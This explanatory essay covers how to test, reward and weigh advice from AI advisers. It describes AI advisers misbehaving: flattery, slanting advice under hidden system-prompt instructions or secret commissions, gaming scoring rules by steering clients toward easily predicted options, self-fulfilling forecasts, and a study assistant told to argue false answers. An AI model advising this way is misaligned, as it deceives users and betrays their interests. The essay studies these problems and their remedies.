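Conlon and Schwardmann tested two chatbots that were identical except that one had a hidden instruction in its system prompt to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The instruction roughly doubled the tilt in the chatbot's arguments, from 29 to 59 percentage points. In Cheng and colleagues' real-conflict experiment, opposite instructions made the same model an approving or a disapproving adviser, and participants described the two as objective about equally often. Both experiments varied flattery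 rather than selling, so they don't measure how many people would sign a worse lease, but they do show that people may not recognise slanted advice.

If the baker asks whether anyone pays for the adviser's recommendations, a "yes" is informative, but a "no" may only mean that the model doesn't know or has instructions not to discuss it. She can learn more by giving the adviser two leases, one from the property company and one from a private landlord, and then asking again with the names swapped. If it recommends the same owner both times, despite the different terms, it favours that owner. There can be an innocent reason, such as the other owner's poor reputation for repairs, so she should ask the adviser for its reason and check it.

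An organisation choosing an adviser for many people can repeat this test on a larger scale. It might write 20 pairs of equally good leases and toss a coin to decide which lease in each pair carries the company's name. An adviser with no favourite should choose the company's lease about ten times. It would choose the company's lease 16 or more times in only about 0.6% of such tests.

Name swaps can't reveal what an adviser leaves out. The baker should therefore look up a few properties herself before she asks for suggestions, and see whether the adviser finds them. If it misses a cheaper shop on the same street, she can ask about that shop by name. She should also ask an adviser from a company that has no property to sell.

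### What developers promise and what tests find

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says Claude should give people its honest assessment even when they won't like it, and should avoid flattery. It also says Anthropic's own interests should get no special weight in Claude's advice. Businesses that deploy Claude may restrict what it discusses, but they may not turn it against the basic interests of its users, and Claude should tell users when there is something it can't help with. On that reading, a property company could limit Claude to discussing the company's own premises but could not have it deceive the baker about them in ways that harm her.

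OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, also tells them not to flatter users, change their position merely to agree, or treat earning revenue for OpenAI as a goal in itself. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to steer the model away from sycophancy through its training and system prompts.

These documents state aims, which ChatGPT and Claude did not fully meet in Klem and Peters's study. Results from developers' own tests can look much better. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports Anthropic's scores on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower means less sycophantic. Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and the newer Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, over roughly 4,000 automated investigations each.

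The two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. They cover different models, and in its audit Anthropic looks for unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology. An adviser can avoid all of these and still accept the baker's one-sided account of her quarrel with the landlord, which Klem and Peters would count as sycophancy. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking. Klem and Peters point to two earlier tests of the same models, in which Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic in one and the least in the other. A buyer who sees a low sycophancy score should find out which behaviour the testers counted and whether they used the app or the API.

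## Rewarding an adviser for honest recommendations

Tests for flattery and divided loyalty can catch dishonest advice once the adviser has given it. Economists and computer scientists have also studied how to reward advisers so that honest advice earns them the most. Their results apply to any adviser that seeks the highest expected reward, such as a consultant with a contract, and they partly apply to AI systems in training.

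### Why a proper scoring rule makes honesty pay

A scoring rule sets a forecaster's reward based on the forecast and the outcome. The rule is proper if stating their true belief maximizes the forecaster's expected reward, and strictly proper if every other answer has a lower expected reward. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that paying an expert $5 whatever happens is proper because the expert can't gain by lying, but useless because the expert has no reason to be accurate.

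The squared error used in the Brier score gives a strictly proper rule:

score = 1 − (forecast − outcome)²

If the adviser believes the chance is p and reports f, its expected score is:

1 − p × (1 − p) − (f − p)²

The adviser controls only the last term, a penalty that is zero when f equals p. If the adviser believes the baker's shop has a 70% chance, it expects 0.79 from reporting 70% and 0.75 from reporting 90%.

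Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward exaggeration. If the score were 1 minus the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an adviser who believed an event was 70% likely would expect to score 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

A proper scoring rule works when somebody checks every forecast and the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most research implicitly assumes the second condition, though McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. Unlike a weather forecast, advice often fails to meet either condition.

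### The option nobody tries

Suppose the baker has decided to open a second shop and is choosing between a site by the station and a site by the park. The adviser believes the station site has a 60% chance of success and the park site 10%. The baker will choose the site with the higher forecast and score the adviser on that site alone, because she will never learn how the other would have done.

| What the adviser reports | Site she takes | Her chance of success | Adviser's expected score |
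|---|---|---|---|
| Station 60%, park 10% (honest) | Station | 60% | 1 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.76 |
| Station 5%, park 10% | Park | 10% | 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 |

The adviser gains by lying because the park shop's failure is easier to predict than the station shop's success. Checking its record wouldn't expose the lie, because its 10% forecasts are well calibrated and nobody can test the 5% forecast.

The adviser could still gain if she were willing to reject both sites. Its forecast for the park would have to be above her 40% break-even point, so it might report 5% for the station and 41% for the park. Its expected score would be 0.81, still better than 0.76, although a long record would show that its 41% forecasts were too high.

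In 2010, the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper when the forecasts fully determine the client's choice (Chen and Kash, 2011, *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*). The adviser's reward can't depend on the accuracy of a forecast for an option that the client never tries.

They also found a partial solution for a single adviser, which is to award the 1 point only if the chosen option succeeds:

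score = outcome − (forecast − outcome)²

An honest adviser's expected reward is now p², which is 0.36 for the station site and 0.01 for the park site, so it has an incentive to recommend the station. It still has no incentive to be accurate about the park site, as long as it ranks that site lower. This does the baker little harm if she only needs to know which site is better.

The solution fails in a decision market, where several experts take turns revising the forecasts for each option and each is paid for improving on the previous forecast. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market gives solar a 67% chance and wind 40%. The last expert agrees about wind but believes solar has only a 33% chance. If she says so, the company chooses wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the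 wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and she can expect to earn money for correcting the solar forecast.

### Choosing at random

The client can restore honesty by sometimes taking an option with a lower forecast. Chen and colleagues prove that this works if every option has some chance of being chosen and the client divides the score by the chosen option's chance. They compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

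Suppose the baker takes the site with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other site 10% of the time. An honest adviser's expected score is:

0.9 × (0.76 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.91 / 0.1) = 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67

The selection chances cancel out, so the adviser can't gain by changing which site she is likely to take. If it reports 5% for the station site, its expected score for that forecast falls from 0.76 to 0.46 and the total falls to 1.37.

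Rewarding honesty this way is expensive for the baker. The station site has an expected gain of 20,000 and the park site an expected loss of 30,000, so taking the park site one time in ten lowers her expected gain to 15,000. Taking it one time in 100 would reduce the cost to 500, but she would then have to multiply the adviser's score by 100 whenever she took it. At a payment of 100 per point, the adviser would normally receive at most about 100 but could occasionally receive 10,000. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies these swings in payment as a general drawback of the method.

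The adviser must also believe that she will follow the random draw. But few bakers would sign a ten-year lease at the park site because of a random draw after hearing that it has a 10% chance. Random choice suits small, repeated decisions much better. A chain with 200 bakeries could test two window displays by putting the one with the lower forecast in a few shops.

Choosing at random can make matters worse if the scores are not weighted correctly. In an example from Chen and Kash, a decision market gives two options 80% and 70% chances of success, and the client picks between them with probabilities proportional to those figures. Under a scoring rule that would keep a single expert honest, a trader who agrees with the market does best by changing both forecasts to 75%, so the client can no longer tell which option is better.

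The client can also score the adviser on something she can observe for every option. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists such substitute outcomes among the known remedies. The baker could ask how many people will pass each site on a particular Saturday, then count them at both. The adviser would have good reason to forecast those numbers accurately, but the baker would still have to judge how many passers-by would buy bread.

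She could also make two advisers compete. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) analyses rules under which one adviser's gain is the other's loss. Suppose each adviser receives its own score minus its rival's, both believe the true chances are 60% for the station and 10% for the park, and the baker averages their forecasts. To steer her to the park site against an honest rival, one adviser might report 0% for the station and 60% for the park. The averages are then 30% and 35%, so she chooses the park. But the dishonest adviser's expected score is 0.66 and its rival's is 0.91, so it expects to lose 0.25 by lying. Steering her to an easily predicted site no longer helps an adviser, because its rival can also forecast that site more easily. After the subtraction, the two scores always add up to zero, so she has to pay the advisers separately for taking part.

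### Giving the adviser a share of the result

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a client who always follows the recommendation and won't choose at random. The simplest way to reward honest recommendations is to give the adviser a share of the client's gains and losses.

With a 1% share, the baker's adviser expects to gain 200 (1% of 20,000) if she takes the station site and lose 300 (1% of 30,000) if she takes the park site. The lie that raised its score from 0.76 to 0.91 would now leave it 500 worse off. If it expected both sites to lose money, it would do best to recommend neither.

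However, a fixed share gives the adviser no reason to state the true probability. It could recommend the station site and claim a 95% chance of success, which might lead the baker to borrow too much. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the client can learn the expected value by selling the adviser shares at a rising price. The adviser keeps buying until the next share costs more than the adviser expects it to pay.

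Under Othman and Sandholm's rule for a single adviser, the adviser forecasts the chance f that the shop will succeed and buys 2f shares for a total of f². Each share pays 1 if the shop succeeds. An adviser that believes the chance is 60% buys 1.2 shares for 0.36 and expects to get 0.72 back. Buying more or fewer shares would lower its expected profit.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that, when the client always follows the recommendation, she can learn only the expected value of its results in this way. Rewarding the adviser for accuracy about anything else, such as the chance of one particular level of profit, gives it a reason to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. Under the version of the squared-error rule they use, an honest forecast has an expected score of 0.25 if the best option could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, but an honest forecast for an option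 that always ends in the same bad outcome scores 1. They also warn against letting advisers bet against the client's project, because the advisers would then profit from its failure.

The adviser has to share the losses as well as the gains. If the baker pays the adviser 1% of any gain and charges it nothing for a loss, it will recommend a shop with a 10% chance of success, because its expected payment is 60 if the shop opens and nothing otherwise. Some advisers will refuse to accept losses or be unable to pay them.

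The contract must also reflect what the client cares about. If a shop has a 50% chance of success, a 1% share of the money gives the adviser an expected gain of 100, so it recommends opening. But a baker who counts losses twice as heavily as gains would rather not open. She can correct this by charging the adviser 2% of any loss, which turns its expected gain into an expected loss of 100.

A commission from someone else can outweigh the share. If the park site's landlord secretly pays the adviser 1,000 per lease, that more than covers the 500 it loses by lying, so the baker would need to offer a share above 2% to keep it honest. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs payments for advisers with a personal stake in the client's decision, compensating them for what they give up when the client acts on an honest forecast. But to set such a payment, the baker has to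 know about the commission.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a regulator asks an adviser how likely a bank is to fail, and publishes the answer. If the forecast is below 50%, depositors stay calm and the chance of failure is 5%. If it is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 98%.

Forecasts of 5% and 98% are both accurate once published. Under the squared-error rule, the adviser expects a score of 0.95 from the first and 0.98 from the second, so it expects a higher score if it publishes the 98% forecast and causes the run.

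Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's belief after publication. They show that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. For example, suppose depositors react gradually, so that a bank's chance of failure is 20% plus 0.7 times the forecast. The only fixed point is about 67%, and its expected score is 0.78. A forecast of 100% is wrong and more harmful, since it raises the chance of failure to 90%, but its expected score is 0.90.

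For yes/no questions, they found scoring rules that bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point, if the forecast has only a limited effect on the outcome. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. A fixed point can still be disastrous, as the 98% forecast shows. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied forecasters who can influence events in a model that includes audits. In that model, strictly proper rules did not deter manipulation, but a simple class of other rules did.

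Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed an oracle that answers as if nobody will ever read what it writes. The design works roughly like this:

1. The oracle writes its answer.
2. A random device occasionally hides the answer, say one time in 100.
3. If the answer stays visible, people may use it, but it earns the oracle no score.
4. If the device hides the answer, an automatic check scores it once the outcome is known.

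The oracle's answer affects its score only when no depositor has seen it, so the oracle forecasts a 5% chance of failure and can't gain by starting a run. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) traces the causes of the oracle's reward and also concludes that the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts disappears.

Armstrong's design also suits warnings, because it doesn't penalise the oracle when somebody acts on a warning and prevents the harm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that prove false because somebody acted on them. If the oracle warns that a bank will fail and the regulator rescues it, an ordinary scoring rule penalises the oracle for a useful warning.

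However, the device hides one warning in 100, even when the danger is real. The design also can't solve the baker's problem with the two sites. When the device hides the answer, she chooses without it, so the oracle is never scored on a site she would take only on its advice.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits how much information the oracle can transmit. An oracle that can only pick one of four opening dates for a shop has far less opportunity to manipulate the baker than one that writes her a long letter.

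### When the client may also ask an AI

An adviser who wants the client to make the right decision may still give a false estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser whose client may also consult a personal AI assistant. The adviser, who could be a human professional or a company's own system, can predict the assistant's advice but doesn't know whether the client will ask for it.

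Suppose the baker's accountant expects first-year sales of 200,000, which is also her own first guess. He knows that a popular chatbot would say 260,000. The client in the model takes a weighted average of the estimates she has, so he lowers his figure to offset the chatbot's:

his recommendation = his estimate − Δ × (AI's estimate − his estimate)

Δ = (1 + 1/a) × p × t / ((1 − p) × (1 + t)² + p)

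Here p is the chance that she consults the AI, a is the weight she gives the accountant relative to her own guess, and t is the weight she gives the AI relative to those two combined. (If her guess differed from his estimate, he would correct for that too.) If there is a 50% chance that she consults the AI, and she trusts it twice as much as either the accountant or herself, then p is 0.5 and both a and t are 1. This makes Δ 0.4, so the accountant says 176,000.

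She then settles on 188,000 if she doesn't consult the chatbot and 224,000 if she does. If he had given his honest figure, she would have settled on 200,000 or 230,000 respectively. His adjustment reduces the average squared error, but it misleads her if she relies on him alone. If he were certain she would ask the chatbot, he would say 80,000, and her average would be exactly 200,000.

The accountant behaves like an adviser with a share of the result, because he cares about his client's final decision and not the accuracy of his own figure. A share can therefore lead an adviser to report false numbers when the client combines advice from several sources. The accountant's client can give him less reason to do this by showing him the chatbot's estimate and asking what is wrong with it.

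Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 participants as part of a university course. When participants saw advice labelled as coming from a company's AI and a personal AI, they gave 37% of the weight in their final forecasts to the company's AI, 28% to the personal AI and 35% to their own first estimate. In one comparison, the researchers moved the company's advice so that it was as far from the right answer as the personal AI's advice, but on the opposite side. The average error fell by 5.5 points, but the 95% range ran from a 15.4-point reduction to a 4.5-point increase, so the adjustment may not have helped. The researchers also needed the right answer to make the adjustment, and a real adviser wouldn't have it.

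### How far this applies to language models

Developers do not train language models by offering them contracts like these. If the baker promises ChatGPT 1% of her profits, it may word its answer differently, but it still has no stake in her shop.

The results matter more for training, where the reward serves as the contract. People's approval is not a proper scoring rule, because it rewards answers people like whether or not they are accurate. A developer could instead score a model's probabilities on questions whose outcomes will be public and which the model can't affect, such as next month's flour price. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to penalize wrong answers on factual tests follows similar reasoning.

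Training on recommendations brings back the problem of the untried site. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used strictly proper decision scoring rules to train simulated agents. The agents' reports guided repeated choices between options, and the agents learned the task from their scores. They were not language models, and success in a simulation is weak evidence about advice to real people. But the experiment suggests that random choice could be practical in simulation, where taking the worse option harms nobody.

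Developers could also reward a model for how well its users do, which would be similar to giving an adviser a share of the result. But if the reward counted only money, it could encourage the model to mislead the baker, as in the earlier example of the false 70%.

Even a proper rule doesn't guarantee an honest model. The proofs assume an adviser that finds the answer with the highest expected reward, but training only pushes a model toward doing so. A model that learned to give honest probabilities for flour prices may not do the same when a hopeful baker asks about her shop.

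A contract can still influence the company that sells the advice. If the company receives 1% of its clients' gains and repays 1% of their losses, it has a financial reason to check whether its system recommends good sites and to correct the system if it doesn't.

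## Deciding how much weight to give the advice

Suppose the baker's adviser has passed her tests for accuracy, flattery and divided loyalty. Before she asked, she thought the second shop had a 30% chance of success, but the adviser's estimate is 70%. She should open the shop at 70% but not at 30%, so her decision depends on how far she moves her estimate towards the adviser's.

### Measuring the weight of advice

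The weight of advice is the share of that distance she moves:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If she settles on 50%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Any weight above 0.25 takes her past her break-even point of 40%, so she would open the shop at a weight of 0.3 as well as at 1. A baker who counts losses twice as heavily breaks even at 57% and would open only at a weight above about 0.68.

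The measure works only if she settles on her first estimate before she sees the advice. It also becomes erratic when her first estimate is close to the advice. If she starts at 68%, hears 70% and ends at 72%, her weight is 2, although she has barely changed her mind. Averages can mislead too, because an average of 0.5 may mean that everyone went halfway or that half the people adopted the advice and the rest ignored it.

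### The best weight

Suppose the baker's estimates have a typical error of 20 points and the adviser's have a typical error of 10 (the square root of the average squared error). If neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, this weight gives the smallest average squared error:

weight = (her error)² / ((her error)² + (adviser's error)²) = 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8

She should therefore settle on 62%. Estimates combined this way are typically off by about 9 points, slightly better than the adviser's 10. If she averaged the two figures equally, her typical error would be about 11 points, and she would do better to accept the adviser's figure. Combining the estimates is more accurate than using the adviser's figure alone only if she gives that figure a weight between 0.6 and 1.

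She won't know either error this precisely, but she may not need to. The best weight is above 0.25 unless the adviser's typical error is more than about 1.7 times hers. So if hers is 20 points, she should open unless the adviser's is above about 35. The baker who counts losses twice needs an adviser with a typical error below about 14 points before opening.

She can use the market stall to estimate these errors. She and the adviser can each forecast each week's takings, and after 20 weeks she can compare their errors. If her typical error is 200 and the adviser's is 100, the adviser's forecasts of takings deserve a weight of about 0.8. Its advice on a ten-year lease may deserve less, because neither of them has a record on such decisions.

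A weighted average can also be too cautious. Suppose half of all second shops succeed, and the baker and the adviser each arrive at 70% from completely separate evidence. Each body of evidence multiplies the odds of success by 7/3, so together they raise the odds from 1 to about 5.4, or 84%. Averaging the two estimates would still give 70%. It is therefore better to exchange evidence than just numbers. If the baker knows that a supermarket will open across the road, she should tell the adviser and ask again, because changing the weights can't make up for a fact the adviser didn't have.

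### When the errors are shared

The baker may have got her 30% from the same trade report that the adviser found online. If the report's sales figures are out of date, both estimates will be wrong in the same direction, and combining them won't cancel the error.

Let s be her typical error, a the adviser's, and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The best weight is then:

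weight = (s² − r × s × a) / (s² + a² − 2 × r × s × a)

If her error is 20 points and the adviser's is 10, the best weight on the advice rises from 0.8 when their errors have a correlation of 0 to 0.875 at 0.25 and 1 at 0.5, where her own estimate adds nothing. Above 0.5 the formula gives a weight greater than 1, which would put her final estimate beyond the advice, further from her own. That would be safe only if she knew the errors very accurately, so in practice she should stop at 1.

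If she and the adviser are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1, but averaging helps less as that correlation rises. If each has a typical error of 10 points, the average has a typical error of about 7 when the errors are independent and nearly 10 when the correlation is 0.9. Two chatbots that learned from much the same text are likely to make similar errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a chatbot and someone who has run a shop on that street.

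### Earlier research on machine advice

Research on automation bias began with pilots in flight simulators, who sometimes missed faults that an automated system had failed to flag or acted on its false alarms. Later studies found similar errors among clinicians using computer aids. In research on forecasting programs, however, people relied on the programs too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this "algorithm aversion" in 2015, and *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* quotes a definition in which forecasters often choose a human over a more accurate algorithm. People were especially likely to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. But *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people prefer algorithmic to human judgement, and cited experiments from the 1990s in which people still preferred a computer's output after seeing it err. These studies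 mostly involved fixed outputs such as numbers or alarms, whereas a chatbot can also argue for its answer.

### Moving part of the way

*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that people only partly follow AI advice. The study involved 400 employed adults in South Korea whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. In spring 2024, participants divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then saw one of two randomly assigned AI recommendations and could revise their choices. One recommendation put 30% into a very high-risk product, while the other put 5% there and spread the money more widely. Participants earned a bonus based on a simulation of their final portfolio.

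About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in the final portfolios, with a 95% range of 30% to 43%. This corresponds to an average weight of about 0.37, because two groups that start from the same place and give their advice weight w end up w times as far apart as the recommendations they received. Most participants (81%) revised their portfolios, and nearly all of those moved towards the recommendation, by about half the suggested amount. A weight of 0.37 would take the baker from 30% to about 45%, which is enough for her to open the shop.

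Half of the participants also saw a short explanation of the recommendation. The share that carried over was 41% with the explanation and 32% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rebholz (2024), in *Conversational User Interfaces*, found that explanations increased the weight that 472 people gave ChatGPT's advice when making numerical estimates. An explanation may matter more when it supplies a fact that people can use in an estimate than when it restates a trade-off between risk and return.

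When asked afterwards, 27% of Choi and colleagues' participants believed that their original portfolio had offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the recommendation, but only 3% of the original portfolios were at least as good on both. The study can't show whether 0.37 was too low, because people who can tolerate more risk may reasonably choose a different portfolio. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes a laboratory study, published in *Communications Psychology*, that used advice of known quality. Its participants adapted to their advisers but still used good advice less well than they could have.

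### Taking the whole answer

Other experiments found much stronger deference. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They gave people reasoning problems and an optional chatbot, and secretly controlled whether the chatbot's answers were right. In an experiment with 359 participants, people followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*.

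These rates cover only the problems on which people opened the chat, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. People opened it on 54.4% of problems when its answer was right and 52.8% when it was wrong, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. They therefore opened the chat and followed its advice on about 42% of the problems where that advice was wrong (0.528 × 0.798), though some would have made the same mistake without it.

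Participants answered about 46% of the problems correctly on their own, 71% when the chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. The chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when it was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong, so it would raise average accuracy as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15 / 40). Even very uncritical people can therefore benefit from a mediocre adviser if every mistake does the same harm. They would do badly if its rare mistakes were the most harmful ones. They might not notice, because having the chatbot raised participants' confidence by 11.7 points even though about half of its answers were faulty, according to The Evidence-Based Investor.

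Following AI advice is often sensible, so it is hard to tell whether someone who follows it is using good judgement or trusting it blindly. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) addressed this by using questions that their chosen AI almost always got wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always say they didn't know.

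| Experiment | Share of "I don't know" answers without AI | Share with AI |
|---|---|---|
| First study (314 people) | 36% | 6% |
| Replication (310 people) | 44% | 3% |
| Advice shown automatically, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Advice shown automatically, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

When money was at stake, participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only if they were more than 50% sure. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average confidence of participants playing for money was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. Given their confidence, those with AI had good reason to answer, but they were wrong to trust the advice so much. They answered only 17% of the questions correctly, compared with 33% for those without AI.

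Money made people somewhat more careful. In another experiment, participants who were reminded of the payments before every question asked for advice an average of 4.53 times out of six, compared with 5.27 for those with no money at stake.

The researchers picked questions the AI would get wrong and didn't tell participants. Asking an AI about a film is usually reasonable, and Marcoccia and colleagues found that several newer models were often right on all but the hardest question. The experiments therefore show how little protection people have when an adviser is wrong, but not how often ordinary users are misled.

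Plans can produce a similar problem. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered them an AI plan with a key step deliberately removed. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans but tended to miss important information. In a second study, which assigned the advice at random, seeing it increased people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The baker could likewise feel better prepared after receiving a polished three-page plan that leaves out the hygiene inspection.

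### Advisers that are always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop listening to an adviser that keeps making mistakes. Participants first answered, on their own, questions about science, logic and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, whether it was true or false. In the first four conversations, the assistant was either always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

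When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on a helpful assistant 67% of the time and on an unhelpful one only 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Participants evidently couldn't tell from the conversation alone which assistant to trust.

Feedback was only a partial remedy. In the first experiment, even after giving four wrong answers in a row, the unhelpful assistant persuaded 61% of participants to switch answers on a final question they had felt unsure about, compared with roughly 40% expected by chance. Participants could tell that the assistant was often wrong, but not whether it was making honest errors or had been told to mislead them. That difference matters to the baker because she can give an ignorant adviser better information but should stop using a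 dishonest one.

In another experiment, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time. These results may overstate the influence of an ordinary chatbot, because Jones and colleagues told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to invent facts.

### Disliking AI advice and using it anyway

People who say they distrust AI may follow its advice as much as anyone else. Ракурс's *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a Ukrainian news report, describes a study of more than 1,250 people by Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London. Participants said whether they would prefer advice from a human or an AI, then made an investment decision with real money. They then received advice from one or the other, chosen at random, and could change their decision. Most preferred human advice,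 but AI and human advice influenced their decisions equally.

People can respond differently when they only imagine getting advice. *Do people trust AI on financial decisions?*, published in The Conversation, describes a study that asked 3,600 people in the United States to imagine receiving stock market advice. They said they were less likely to follow it if AI was involved. Their answers may better reflect which adviser they would choose than what they would do with the advice once they had it. Similarly, users in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) preferred a system whose inputs experts and an algorithm had selected together, but relied on it no more than on the alternatives.

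Sometimes advice has no measurable effect, as in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues. About 420 people decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. They gave an average of £25.80 after talking to an AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

One reason may be that the AI and human advisers recommended almost the same amounts when they named one, £36.70 and £35.90 on average. The AI named an amount in 64% of conversations and the humans in 33%. When the researchers asked the same AI to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation it adapted to the people it was advising, so it had less chance to change their minds. People can give advice a lot of weight and still change their decision only a little, because the adviser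 recommends something close to what they already intended.

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from how researchers measure reliance. People in the pension study could move a little or a lot, but people taking a multiple-choice test can only keep their answer or change it. If 100 bakers all started at 30%, heard 70% and used a weight of 0.37, they would all reach 45% and open their shops. A study that recorded only the decision would count them all as following the advice, although each had moved less than halfway towards it.

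Prior knowledge matters too. The pension participants already had a portfolio in front of them, while most of the film questions asked about details that few people remember. Jones and colleagues found that people were harder to persuade when they were more confident in their first answer. The baker may therefore resist bad advice about bread but accept equally bad advice about lease law. Her confidence will protect her only if it reflects knowledge, as the pension participants' mistaken beliefs about their own portfolios show.

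People also have more reason to defer to an AI on questions with a right answer than on questions of taste or conscience. An AI may identify the colour of a uniform more reliably than the person asking, but it can't work out how much that person wants to give to charity.

Feedback helps people notice bad advice, and incentives make them check it more carefully. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), participants in Shaw and Nave's research were far more likely to override wrong advice when they were paid for accuracy and saw the result of each answer. However, the payments in all these experiments were small, and none of the participants was risking a business. Higher stakes might make people check more or make them more eager to let someone else decide.

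### Whether people and AI do better together

The most widely cited evidence on this is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse on decisions and better on creative tasks such as writing. It also tended to do better when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most did not involve language models like today's.

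Someone who overrules a good adviser can end up with worse answers than the adviser gave. Suppose an AI gives the right answer to 80 out of 100 yes/no questions. The baker rejects 20 of its answers, eight of which are wrong. She corrects eight mistakes and introduces 12 new ones, leaving 76 right answers. She improves on the AI only if more than half of the answers she rejects are wrong. That gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer mistakes for her to find.

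In later experiments, AI advice helped people in some cases and hurt them in others. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it would average about 51% if its right and wrong answers were equally common. That is hardly better than the chatbot's 50% or the 46% that people scored alone. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants answered 27.5% of questions correctly on their own and only 9.2% with AI, according to IBM. People in both studies received far more wrong advice than a good adviser would give, so the results are better evidence of how well people catch mistakes than of how much an adviser usually helps. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which used an ordinary chatbot, people became more accurate.

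### When to defer, combine or ignore

Under the formula for shared errors, the baker should defer to the adviser if the correlation between their errors is at least the adviser's typical error divided by hers. If the adviser's typical error is 10 points and hers is 20, that means a correlation of 0.5 or more. If she is the more accurate one, she should ignore the adviser when the correlation is at least her typical error divided by the adviser's. At lower correlations, combining the estimates should be more accurate than using either alone.

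She will usually have to apply the rule by judgement:

| What she knows | What she should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser has a much better record on similar questions, and she knows nothing important that it doesn't | Defer | Next month's flour price |
| Both have reasonable records, or each has different information | Combine, after sharing the information | The new shop's first-year sales |
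| She has a much better record, or the advice changes with her stated wishes | Ignore the estimate, but check any new facts | Whether her regular customers would walk to the new street |

If she has no idea who is more accurate, 0.5 is a sensible starting weight. The average of the two estimates can't have a larger typical error than the worse one, and its error is often smaller than either's.

She should also record the advice she rejects and what happens afterwards. If the adviser suggests 40 flour orders and she changes ten, she can check whether her changes prevented more waste and shortages than they caused. If they made things worse, she should change fewer orders. She will learn this from a few months of flour orders, much sooner than she could from a lease.

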